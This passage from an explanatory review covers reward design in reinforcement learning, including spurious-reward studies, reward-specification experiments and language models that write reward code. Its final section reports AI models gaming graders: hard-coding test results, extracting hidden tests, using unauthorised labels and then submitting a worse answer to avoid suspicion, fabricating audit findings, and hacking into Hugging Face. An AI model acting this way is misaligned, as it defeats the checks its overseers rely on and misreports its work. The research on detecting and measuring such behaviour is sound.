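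The usual reply is that a reward carries few bits, but those bits are about the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting the next token of a web page has nothing to do with solving equations, while every reward depends on whether the model solved the equation. Morris and colleagues use this argument to explain their results. Supervised training gives the model a worked solution without marking which parts matter, so the model has to store the wording along with the method. Reinforcement learning gives it many answers with their scores. Helpful features are consistently associated with high scores, and the effects of other features cancel out. This could explain why supervised training needed at least 100 times as many parameters to reach the same performance.

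Ord accepts part of this. He points out that his figures are upper limits, that much internet text has little value, and that partial credit could raise the number of bits per episode. His main prediction is that reinforcement learning will produce great skill in the tasks that developers choose, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared when they scaled up pre-training.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to count. Suppose a base model already has two ways of solving a problem, and one works twice as often as the other. Specifying the better method takes one bit, and a few dozen rewards would probably be enough to identify it. Specifying a method the model doesn't have could take thousands of bits. So the aimed-bits argument explains why strong base models improve rapidly, and the starvation argument explains why the same training does so little for a model that almost never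 succeeds.

### Random and wrong rewards

If rewards only select among existing habits, even a very poor reward might sometimes help. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several reward functions. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

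| Reward of 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| heads on a coin flip | 21.4 |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 |

In the wrong-answer experiment, the model trained on questions where its most common answer was incorrect and earned a reward for repeating that answer. The coin-flip reward ignored the answer, so it carried no information about mathematics, yet it produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve with either reward, and some got worse.

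Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on changes in probability. If the limit is 20%, it stops further increases for a token with a probability of 0.01 once that probability reaches 0.012. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so it never stops the token's probability from rising. The random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel, and the model drifts towards tokens it was already likely to produce.

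This model often writes Python code in its answers, even though it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, it used code in over 90% of its answers. If it had used code every time and those answers had still been right 60.9% of the time, its overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points. The switch to code can therefore account for only about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless the answers with code also became more accurate.

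Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, while Llama3.1-8B can complete only 3.8%. If so, training might bring out memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated calculation problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved the same Qwen model steadily. Random and wrong rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewards with the sign reversed made its performance collapse.

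*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But the analysis treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, so it can't show how many of the gains come from memory.

The review describes a third explanation, based on the strength of the starting model. According to this explanation, the probability limit has too little effect to teach the model anything, and random rewards can also help some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that another group found no consistent improvement from random rewards, and sometimes a decline. The studies used different prompts, limits and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

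An October 2026 experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* supports the idea that the starting model matters most. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With the instruction, training could strengthen the model's mathematical habits even though there was no problem to solve and the reward carried no information.

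These results make it harder to interpret the small adapters. A rise on a familiar benchmark doesn't measure how much information a model got from its rewards, since rewards assigned by coin flip can produce most of that rise. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model with 13 trained parameters, is from the same family as these models, so its gains on older benchmarks may have similar causes.

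### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers also disagree about whether correct rewards teach a model anything new. Their usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. Training that raises pass@1 without raising pass@256 has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

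*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential 2025 argument, based on this test, that trained models often remain within the limits of their base models. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) finds the same pattern for standard GRPO. The trained models do better with one or a few attempts, but as the number of attempts grows to 256, the base models catch up and sometimes overtake them. Training seems to concentrate the model on fewer approaches, so it loses some solutions it used to find occasionally.

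However, a model can learn to solve new problems even as its overall score falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examined problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary training, including some from a benchmark not used in training. The paper attributes the decline in overall pass@256 to continued training on problems that the model already solves. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

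A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so 256 failures don't show that a model can't solve a problem. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a proof that standard training can't make a model produce an answer whose initial probability is exactly zero. This limit matters little in practice, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. The result depends more on whether the model ever finds a good answer during training, or learns something from other problems that makes one more likely. According to the survey, the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

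AlphaZero became very strong without a base model, but it played about eight times as many games as R1-Zero made attempts, and it learned from every move as well as from the results. Many of the pass@k studies use small models and much shorter runs than R1-Zero's. Their results are consistent with the idea that training first makes a model's existing methods more reliable and more slowly expands the range of problems it can solve, mainly when training concentrates on hard problems.

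*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. It found that training changed the probabilities of the final outputs but left these representations largely unchanged. This is evidence for the view that training brings out existing abilities, although the study covers only one kind of representation.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used artificial tasks that reveal which strategy a model is following. Training could teach a model the intended strategy for the kind of problem it was trained on, but the model sometimes fell back on a more fragile strategy when problems were unfamiliar. Ord predicted this kind of narrowness, but it isn't universal. Zhu, Alur and Kang found that a student trained only on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy above the base model's accuracy in programming, general knowledge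 and database queries. For the student trained on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was about 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

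## Studies of how rewards are written: by hand, by search and by language models

A pass-or-fail reward can train a language model because the base model already gets some answers right. A robot that starts with random movements may never succeed, so a sparse reward gives it nothing to learn from. Its designer can instead write a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress at every step. Agents usually learn faster from dense rewards, but these rewards are longer, and each extra term might reward the wrong thing.

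Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, gives examples of both choices. For Go, DeepMind used +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Rule sets for Go occasionally produce different winners, so the programmers had to pick one that a computer can score. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI used a weighted sum of many signals. Dota experts set the weights at the start, and the team adjusted them only a few times. An agent that OpenAI trained on wins and losses alone learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training.

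Sony's designers first rewarded their racing-game agent for progress around the track. When the agent met a fast opponent, it learned to follow behind, which earned reward for progress without risking a crash. After watching this, the designers added a reward for overtaking.

### Thirty designers and a reward of four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward function. They call these participants experts, though 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates.

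The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Eating satisfies the agent for only one step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it must go back to the water. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The sparse reward that matches the score exactly is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is.

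The participants had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues used value iteration to compare the optimal policy for each participant's reward with the optimal policy for the sparse one. In 16 of the 30 cases, the two policies scored differently in at least one layout of food and water, which meant that the participant's reward misstated the task. Most of these rewards failed only when food and water were in opposite corners rather than neighbouring ones.

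One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and set the reward to 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because a trip to the food loses more reward than it gains. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays and drinks gets about 0.3 per step. An agent that reaches the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, gaining an extra 0.7 per step, or 7 in total. It then walks back for nine steps while hungry and thirsty, getting −1 per step instead of 0.3, and so loses 11.7.

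Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each state seemed. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet then chose a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward function suits one learning algorithm but not others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, with the same algorithm, the agent was free of hunger for 138,092 of a million training steps under the discarded reward, but only 1,031 under the submitted one. The 68% overfitting rate is hard to interpret, because a difference of 20,000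 steps with any one algorithm was enough to count and nobody had asked the participants for a reward that worked with every algorithm.

The computer experiments in the same study are more convincing. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner with 5,196 different reward functions, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The rankings of the reward functions under the two discount factors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. In a smaller test of 107 reward functions, most of them written by the participants, the plain sparse reward was the best for two of the four algorithms.

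Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions. One defines the task and measures success. The other helps the agent learn, and the designer treats it as a setting of the learning algorithm.

### Eight checks on rewards for self-driving cars

Driving is harder to specify, because nobody has an agreed score for a good drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that trained cars by reinforcement learning, and studied the rewards in ten of them closely. They propose eight checks:

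| What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a guarantee that it is safe | a penalty for changing lanes |
| Rankings that people would reject | a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | driving scores higher than waiting, even with frequent crashes |
| Loopholes the agent can learn | circling to collect the reward for progress again and again |
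| Missing outcomes | no term for the passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | a collision penalty and a repair bill that both include damage to the car |
| Tuning by trial and error | adjusting the weights until the car drives well |
| An incomplete description | a paper that omits the discount factor |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

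To check a reward's rankings, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. One of the rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2 if the car is entirely in the wrong lane. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, a car that swerves out of its lane and is wrecked halfway gets

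500 × 1 + 60 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.00002 − 1 × 2 ≈ 501

The parked car gets 0, so the reward function ranks the crash higher. Seven of the nine rewards that allow this comparison have the same fault, although one of the seven was for a racing game. The other two rank the parked car higher and are the only ones of the nine without shaping.

Those two fail the check on risk, however. One is for a car crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit gets −1. One that crosses in four seconds gets 0.8, and one that crashes halfway gets −10.1. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, attempting to cross is exactly as good as waiting when

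0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successes for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this reward, driving scores better than waiting if the car covers more than 110 metres per crash. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, as estimated from US accident data. The strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as such a driver would have.

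The intersection reward is short and measures only outcomes, as textbooks recommend, but its collision penalty is far too small. A designer willing to accept at most one crash per 100,000 km would need a penalty of about 9 million instead of 10. The larger number adds only a few digits to the reward, but to choose it the designer has to know how much risk people will accept.

With a penalty that large, an untrained policy could also learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value.

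Some outcomes are hard to measure. A reward proportional to progress gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Combining outcomes is also difficult, and Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life.

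*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found only one general method for validating driving rewards, a set of checks. It argues that people can't carry out some of these checks by hand, because traffic produces too many situations for anyone to verify that a reward never encourages bad driving. The review suggests automating the checks with programs that generate dangerous scenarios.

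### Searching for the best reward

Booth and colleagues adapted their food-and-water task from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which reward a designer should choose when all that matters is how often the agent eats. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and with each one they ran a simple learner for 75,000 steps in grids with food and water in random corners.

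The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. The designer's objective does not include thirst, yet this reward function penalises thirst by 0.04 whenever the agent is hungry. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst when the agent was hungry. When the penalty was much larger than 0.04, the agent ate less, and under some reward functions it spent too much time at the water.

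The plain reward of 1 for not being hungry did very badly in this experiment but was among the best in Booth and colleagues' tests. The studies used different algorithms and lifetimes, which may explain why their results differ.

In a second experiment, food appeared inside closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less when the agent opened a box. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

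None of this could help an ideal procedure. Let J(π) be the designer's objective for a policy π. If the ideal procedure receives that objective as its reward, it returns a policy π* with

J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every policy π

A learner without limits finds π*, the best policy under J. No other reward function can improve on J for this learner, because it could only lead to a policy the learner could already have chosen. If the agent doesn't know its environment, J has to average over the environments it might face and include what the agent loses while learning. A limited learner given J finds a policy worse than π*, so a different reward may lead it to a better one.

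*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) measured how this advantage depends on the learner's limits. The agent looks for a worm in one of three short corridors and can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer's reward is 1 for eating the worm. The alternative adds a bonus for actions that the agent hasn't tried recently. An agent that can't plan at all moves randomly, so its reward function makes no difference. An agent that plans eight steps ahead can always find a route to the worm, and the designer's reward is already the best. Between these extremes the bonus helps, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

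The effect was larger when the agent could see the worm only from the same square. With the designer's reward, it ate about once in 116,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate once in 167. With the best reward found, which gave the bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating, it ate once in 13 steps. An agent that could remember where it had already looked ate once in nine steps, so the bonus made up for most of the missing memory.

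The extra terms in these rewards depend on the learner as well as the task, which is why the rewards can overfit, as Booth and colleagues warn. A reward that makes up for one learner's weaknesses may not suit another, and it can mislead a stronger learner without those weaknesses. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it never changes the optimal policy, but these searches weren't limited to rewards of that form.

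### Language models that write reward code

In 2023 researchers at NVIDIA and several universities automated trial and error with a language model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment, without its reward function, and a sentence describing the task. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
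2. The program trains a policy with each one and scores the policies with a fitness function that people have written, such as whether the robot completed the task.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

The program goes through five rounds of this and restarts the whole search five times, so it tries up to 400 reward functions per task.

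In one printed example, a robot hand has to turn an object. GPT-4's first version of the reward added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so the hand earned more by staying away. A revision corrected this. Another added a penalty for turning the object too fast, but mistakenly made the penalty shrink as the speed rose, from almost 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5 to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A search that selects by score can keep such a mistake as long as the policy still does well.

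In tests with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the task designers' own on 24 of 29 tasks. The average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale. A simulated hand trained on progressively harder tasks also learned to spin a pen, which nobody had achieved before.

The comparison between Eureka's rewards and the human ones isn't entirely even. Eureka had hundreds of attempts and chose its best candidate using the same fitness function that measured the final result. But the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which matters a lot if rewards depend on their settings as much as Booth and colleagues found.

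Eureka starts with a fitness function that already defines what the designer wants. For 20 of the tasks, this function is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka turns this sparse reward into a longer one that a particular algorithm can learn from. The extra content comes from GPT-4's knowledge of programming and robots and from the results of the training runs. The fitness function for driving is in dispute, so such a search would have no reliable way to score candidate rewards.

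The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes two other early systems. Text2Reward revises its reward code after people comment on the robot's behaviour, and it matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. Language to Rewards produces a reward function that a separate planning program uses to control a simulated robot. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on tasks involving many joints, partly because it had to build rewards from fixed templates.

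Newer methods mostly try to give the language model better evidence about what went wrong. Eureka supplies only numbers, such as the average and range of each reward term. *RDA* (2026) adds visual analysis of the robot's movements to identify which part of a task failed. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) deals with teams of agents, where one agent's reward may depend on another's work. It measures which actions the agents favour and how credit for cooperation is divided among them, whereas earlier methods left the language model to guess which incentive had caused a failure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines failures on structured tasks with sparse rewards, and addresses them by having the model revise the reward code using diagnostics from training.

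The search method has also changed. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidates as a tree, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward code. *R²E* (October 2026) keeps Eureka's evolutionary approach but makes it role-driven. Results from different years are hard to compare. *RF-Agent*, for example, reran Eureka with newer and cheaper language models because the original GPT-4 had become expensive and outdated.

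Designers still supply the goal in the prompt. For its comparison with Eureka, *RDA* gives the language model the environment's success condition and asks for a large one-time reward when the agent meets it. The other terms must lie between 0 and 1, but the agent can still earn more by never finishing the task if the one-time reward is too small, as it can with a carelessly designed bonus for progress.

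All these methods take a lot of compute because each candidate needs its own training run. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that rewrites its own control code after every attempt. This takes much less compute, but performance peaks at a lower level on tasks that benefit from long training.

### Byrnes's case for a field of reward design

Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that reward functions are a tiny part of an agent's code but have a massive influence on its behaviour, and he wants a research field devoted to designing them. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Knox and colleagues found that Sutton and Barto's book has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no measure of performance exists.

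Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that could outwit the people supervising them. He thinks the wrong reward function would make such an agent indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody knows the right one. For example, a designer might want to punish lying, but the reward function can penalize only the lies that someone detects. If a lie gains the agent a reward of 0.2 and detection subtracts 1, lying raises its expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty either by being honest or by hiding its lies better. Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour "behaviorist", and thinks they will all eventually fail in this way.

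Byrnes cites the brain as evidence that a better reward function is possible. He regards the innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good as the brain's reward function. He thinks it is located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that the cortex and other areas learn from its signals. People with these drives often become compassionate and follow norms, so at least one reward function can have this result.

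Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that some innate rewards go beyond bodily needs. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. The habit doesn't fade when exploring is no longer paired with food, as it should if the rats had only learned to associate the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in a reward for exploring because exploring helped animals survive and reproduce.

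Byrnes also suggests how innate drives could refer to things that a genome can't describe. Genes can build a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that a spider is hiding nearby. If the reward came only from the detector, closing your eyes would bring relief. He proposes that the brain learns to predict the detector's output from its own thoughts and uses the prediction as part of the reward. The belief then feels bad too, because it resembles seeing a spider. He thinks compassion works similarly, which is why people can feel for a friend who is far away. If so, a short reward function can respond to concepts that the agent has yet to learn.

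Whether the brain does reinforcement learning is controversial. One neuroscientist with whom Byrnes argued dislikes the term because it suggests that rewards come from outside the brain and that the brain maximises a discounted sum of them. Byrnes agrees that rewards are internal signals, and uses the term broadly enough to include them.

A reward function is a small piece of code with a large influence on the policy, but so is the learning rule. Reversing one sign in the learning rule would also turn a winning agent into a losing one. A better reason to study rewards is that their errors are harder to notice. The agent's score rises as expected while the agent gets better at the wrong task, whereas a faulty learning rule keeps the score from rising.

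One commenter suggested finding good rewards by searching in simulations of many interacting agents. Byrnes replied that a search can't help if every reward function it considers is dangerous, so theorists first have to find a family of reward functions that includes some good ones. He agreed that setting the strength of each drive would probably take trial and error, but warned that the test environment would differ from the real world. For example, an AI could come to care about other AIs but not about people.

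Mathewson also wants designers to stop writing rewards by hand, and would prefer to learn them from large collections of human judgements. Byrnes doubts that having an agent learn and adopt a particular person's goals would solve the problems that worry him. A separate question is whether a trained agent pursues its reward at all.

Innate human drives don't make everyone kind, and Byrnes himself notes that people at either extreme of a drive's strength tend to have serious psychological problems. Nobody has written the brain's reward function out as code, so researchers can't yet test it in another learner. The searches by Singh and Sorg suggest that it might not transfer well, because a reward tuned to one learner's limits can work badly for a learner with different limits. Evolution tuned these drives for learners with human bodies, memories and lifespans.

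## Observations of trained systems: when the policy is not the one intended

A trained agent can do something its designer didn't want for two reasons. The policy that maximizes the written reward may be one the designer didn't want, or training may return a policy that doesn't maximize that reward. A better training algorithm helps with the second problem, but if the reward is wrong, it only makes the agent better at the wrong task.

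In principle, we can tell whether the reward or the training is at fault by comparing the returns of the observed and intended policies under the written reward. If the observed policy's return is higher, the reward is at fault, and if it is lower, the training is. If the returns are equal, the reward doesn't favor either policy, and something else determined which one the system learned. In practice, developers of language models rarely publish their reward functions, so outsiders often have to guess the cause.

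### Policies that earn the reward without doing the task

In the classic case of a faulty reward, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a spot where the targets kept reappearing and circled there for points, never completing the race. Suppose a full race earns 1,000 points in two minutes and circling earns 10 points a second. Circling then earns 1,200 points in the same time, so it is the better policy under this reward.

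One observation of circling scoring higher than finishing the race is enough to prove that finishing isn't optimal. Circling may not be optimal either, since some other policy might score higher.

With language models, this usually happens in coding tasks. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the reward is 1 if the function passes five tests. A function that stores the five answers gets the same reward as a correct one. On a harder task, where honest attempts pass 60% of the time, they earn an average reward of 0.6, while stored answers still earn 1. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current models routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on test data and play down problems with their work.

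Some models look for tests that developers have hidden. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests while the evaluation organisation METR was testing it before release. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

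Højmark and colleagues also give rates for two intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On tasks the researchers designed to bring out this behaviour, the two versions reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of attempts, and their final action targeted it in 39–42%. They searched for or read the grading script in up to a third of attempts. Rates on such tasks don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

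Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that got unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some of its score to avoid being caught, so the written score alone doesn't explain what it did.

Most of these observations come from evaluations, during which the model is not updated. They show learned behavior, but not which reward produced it or whether it would have been the best policy in training.

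An experiment with known rewards gives cleaner evidence. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried a reward based on how concerning the findings were, and then a pass-or-fail reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

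Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This method held up better. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In their best set-up, half of the training used such models, and the score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. The theorem that almost every proxy is hackable implies that policies like the first auditors' exist, but not that training will find them, as it did here.

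### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

The agents described so far have been good at getting reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against concluding that such agents are therefore seeking reward. His argument concerns how the training program uses the reward number.

In a policy gradient method, the reward only scales the update to the network's parameters, and the update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. The reward normally isn't an input to the network. This process doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone prefer more of it.

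Training could instead produce a collection of habits triggered by particular situations. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a rubbish-collecting robot, which might have a routine for grabbing whatever its rubbish detector picks out near the centre of its view. Rewards for tidying would strengthen this routine, and the robot would tidy well without knowing that rewards exist.

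Training also strengthens only what the agent does. Suppose the robot could get an enormous reward by tampering with the computer that stores its score. An ideal procedure would find that policy because it considers every policy. Real training can't reinforce tampering until the robot has tried it, and a robot with firmly established tidying habits may never try. Turner's argument is about this gap between real training and the ideal, so it doesn't contradict any theorem about optimal policies.

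A commenter on the essay *Models Don't Get Reward* argues that a trained model may not be trying to maximise anything. If it is, it began doing so only as a result of training, and what it tries to maximise may or may not be reward.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this question used a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) then moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and often went past the coin on the way. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its abilities in new situations but does not pursue the intended goal.

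Training may not have been at fault, though. The written reward gives 1 for touching the coin, but a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end would give every policy the same return on the training levels, because the two events always occur together there. "Get the coin" and "run right" are therefore tied, and an ideal training procedure given only these levels could produce either, depending on how it breaks ties. The policy is suboptimal only if we count the new levels as part of the environment.

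If the coin is somewhere else in 1% of training levels, always running right lowers the average return by up to 0.01 from its maximum of 1. An ideal training procedure would correct for even this small difference. In real training, the signal is weak and occasional, so the policy may settle on running right long before the signal is enough to change it. More varied levels would help, because running right and going to the coin would earn different rewards more often.

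When several policies would earn the same reward, the network's starting point partly determines which one it learns in real training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which training reinforces the strategies a model happens to try early, so the model tries them more. The same post treats a model's reasoning as a special case. Many ways of thinking lead to the same rewarded answer, and the reward function gives them all the same score.

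### Selection for reward-seeking

The strongest reply to Turner accepts that reward works by strengthening computations. The computations it strengthens most are the ones that reliably lead to high reward, and one of these is predicting what the grader will reward and then doing it. This works on almost any task if the model is capable enough and the grader's criteria aren't too hard to predict. A robot vacuum can't do this, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and can often infer that something will score its answer. On this view, long training on many tasks makes reward more likely to become the model's goal, but doesn't guarantee it.

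Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that such reasoning exists and matters. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, which is a premise of the selection argument.

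Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* accepts that selection matters but denies that reward is special. Wanting a high reward in the current episode is one of several similar motives, including wanting to look good in evaluations, that would do about equally well in training. Some of the others may be more likely. These motives could lead to different behaviour after training, so we can't tell from a high score which one a model has.

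It also helps to keep reward-seeking apart from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people constantly confuse them, and gives an example of each combination:

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended actions, high reward | the circling boat | fakes the test results after concluding that this will score higher |
| Intended actions | solves the coding task as asked | considers faking the test results but expects a grader to notice |

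The two entries in the bottom row look the same from outside. A model in the right-hand column might start faking results once it concluded that nobody was checking. Meinke thinks models now fairly consistently end up in that column. As evidence, the post mentions a recent incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Training surely never rewarded that action, so pursuit of a high score explains it more easily than a habit of repeating rewarded actions.

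### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Telling the columns apart requires changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in July 2026. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour.

Stating a grader's preference in the prompt sometimes reveals whether a model seeks reward. The blog version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model answers 4. However, capable models often suspect a test when they see this kind of data, and then choose whatever they think the testers want to see.

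Højmark and colleagues therefore put the beliefs into the model by further training. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks about a world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader prefers one style of Python and users prefer another. The documents describe only what each party likes, never how AI models respond, so that the model can't simply copy a behaviour. The procedure then has three steps:

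1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style *f* and the users prefer the opposite.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses *f*.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the users prefer it

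If 80% of the first copy's programs use *f* and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another party matters because, when early trials described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A change in style could then have been an attempt to please the users.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model meant to favour users over the grader, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to weak training of that model. They also applied the method to a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. That model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for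 the same model without that training. For another, weaker reward hacker, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

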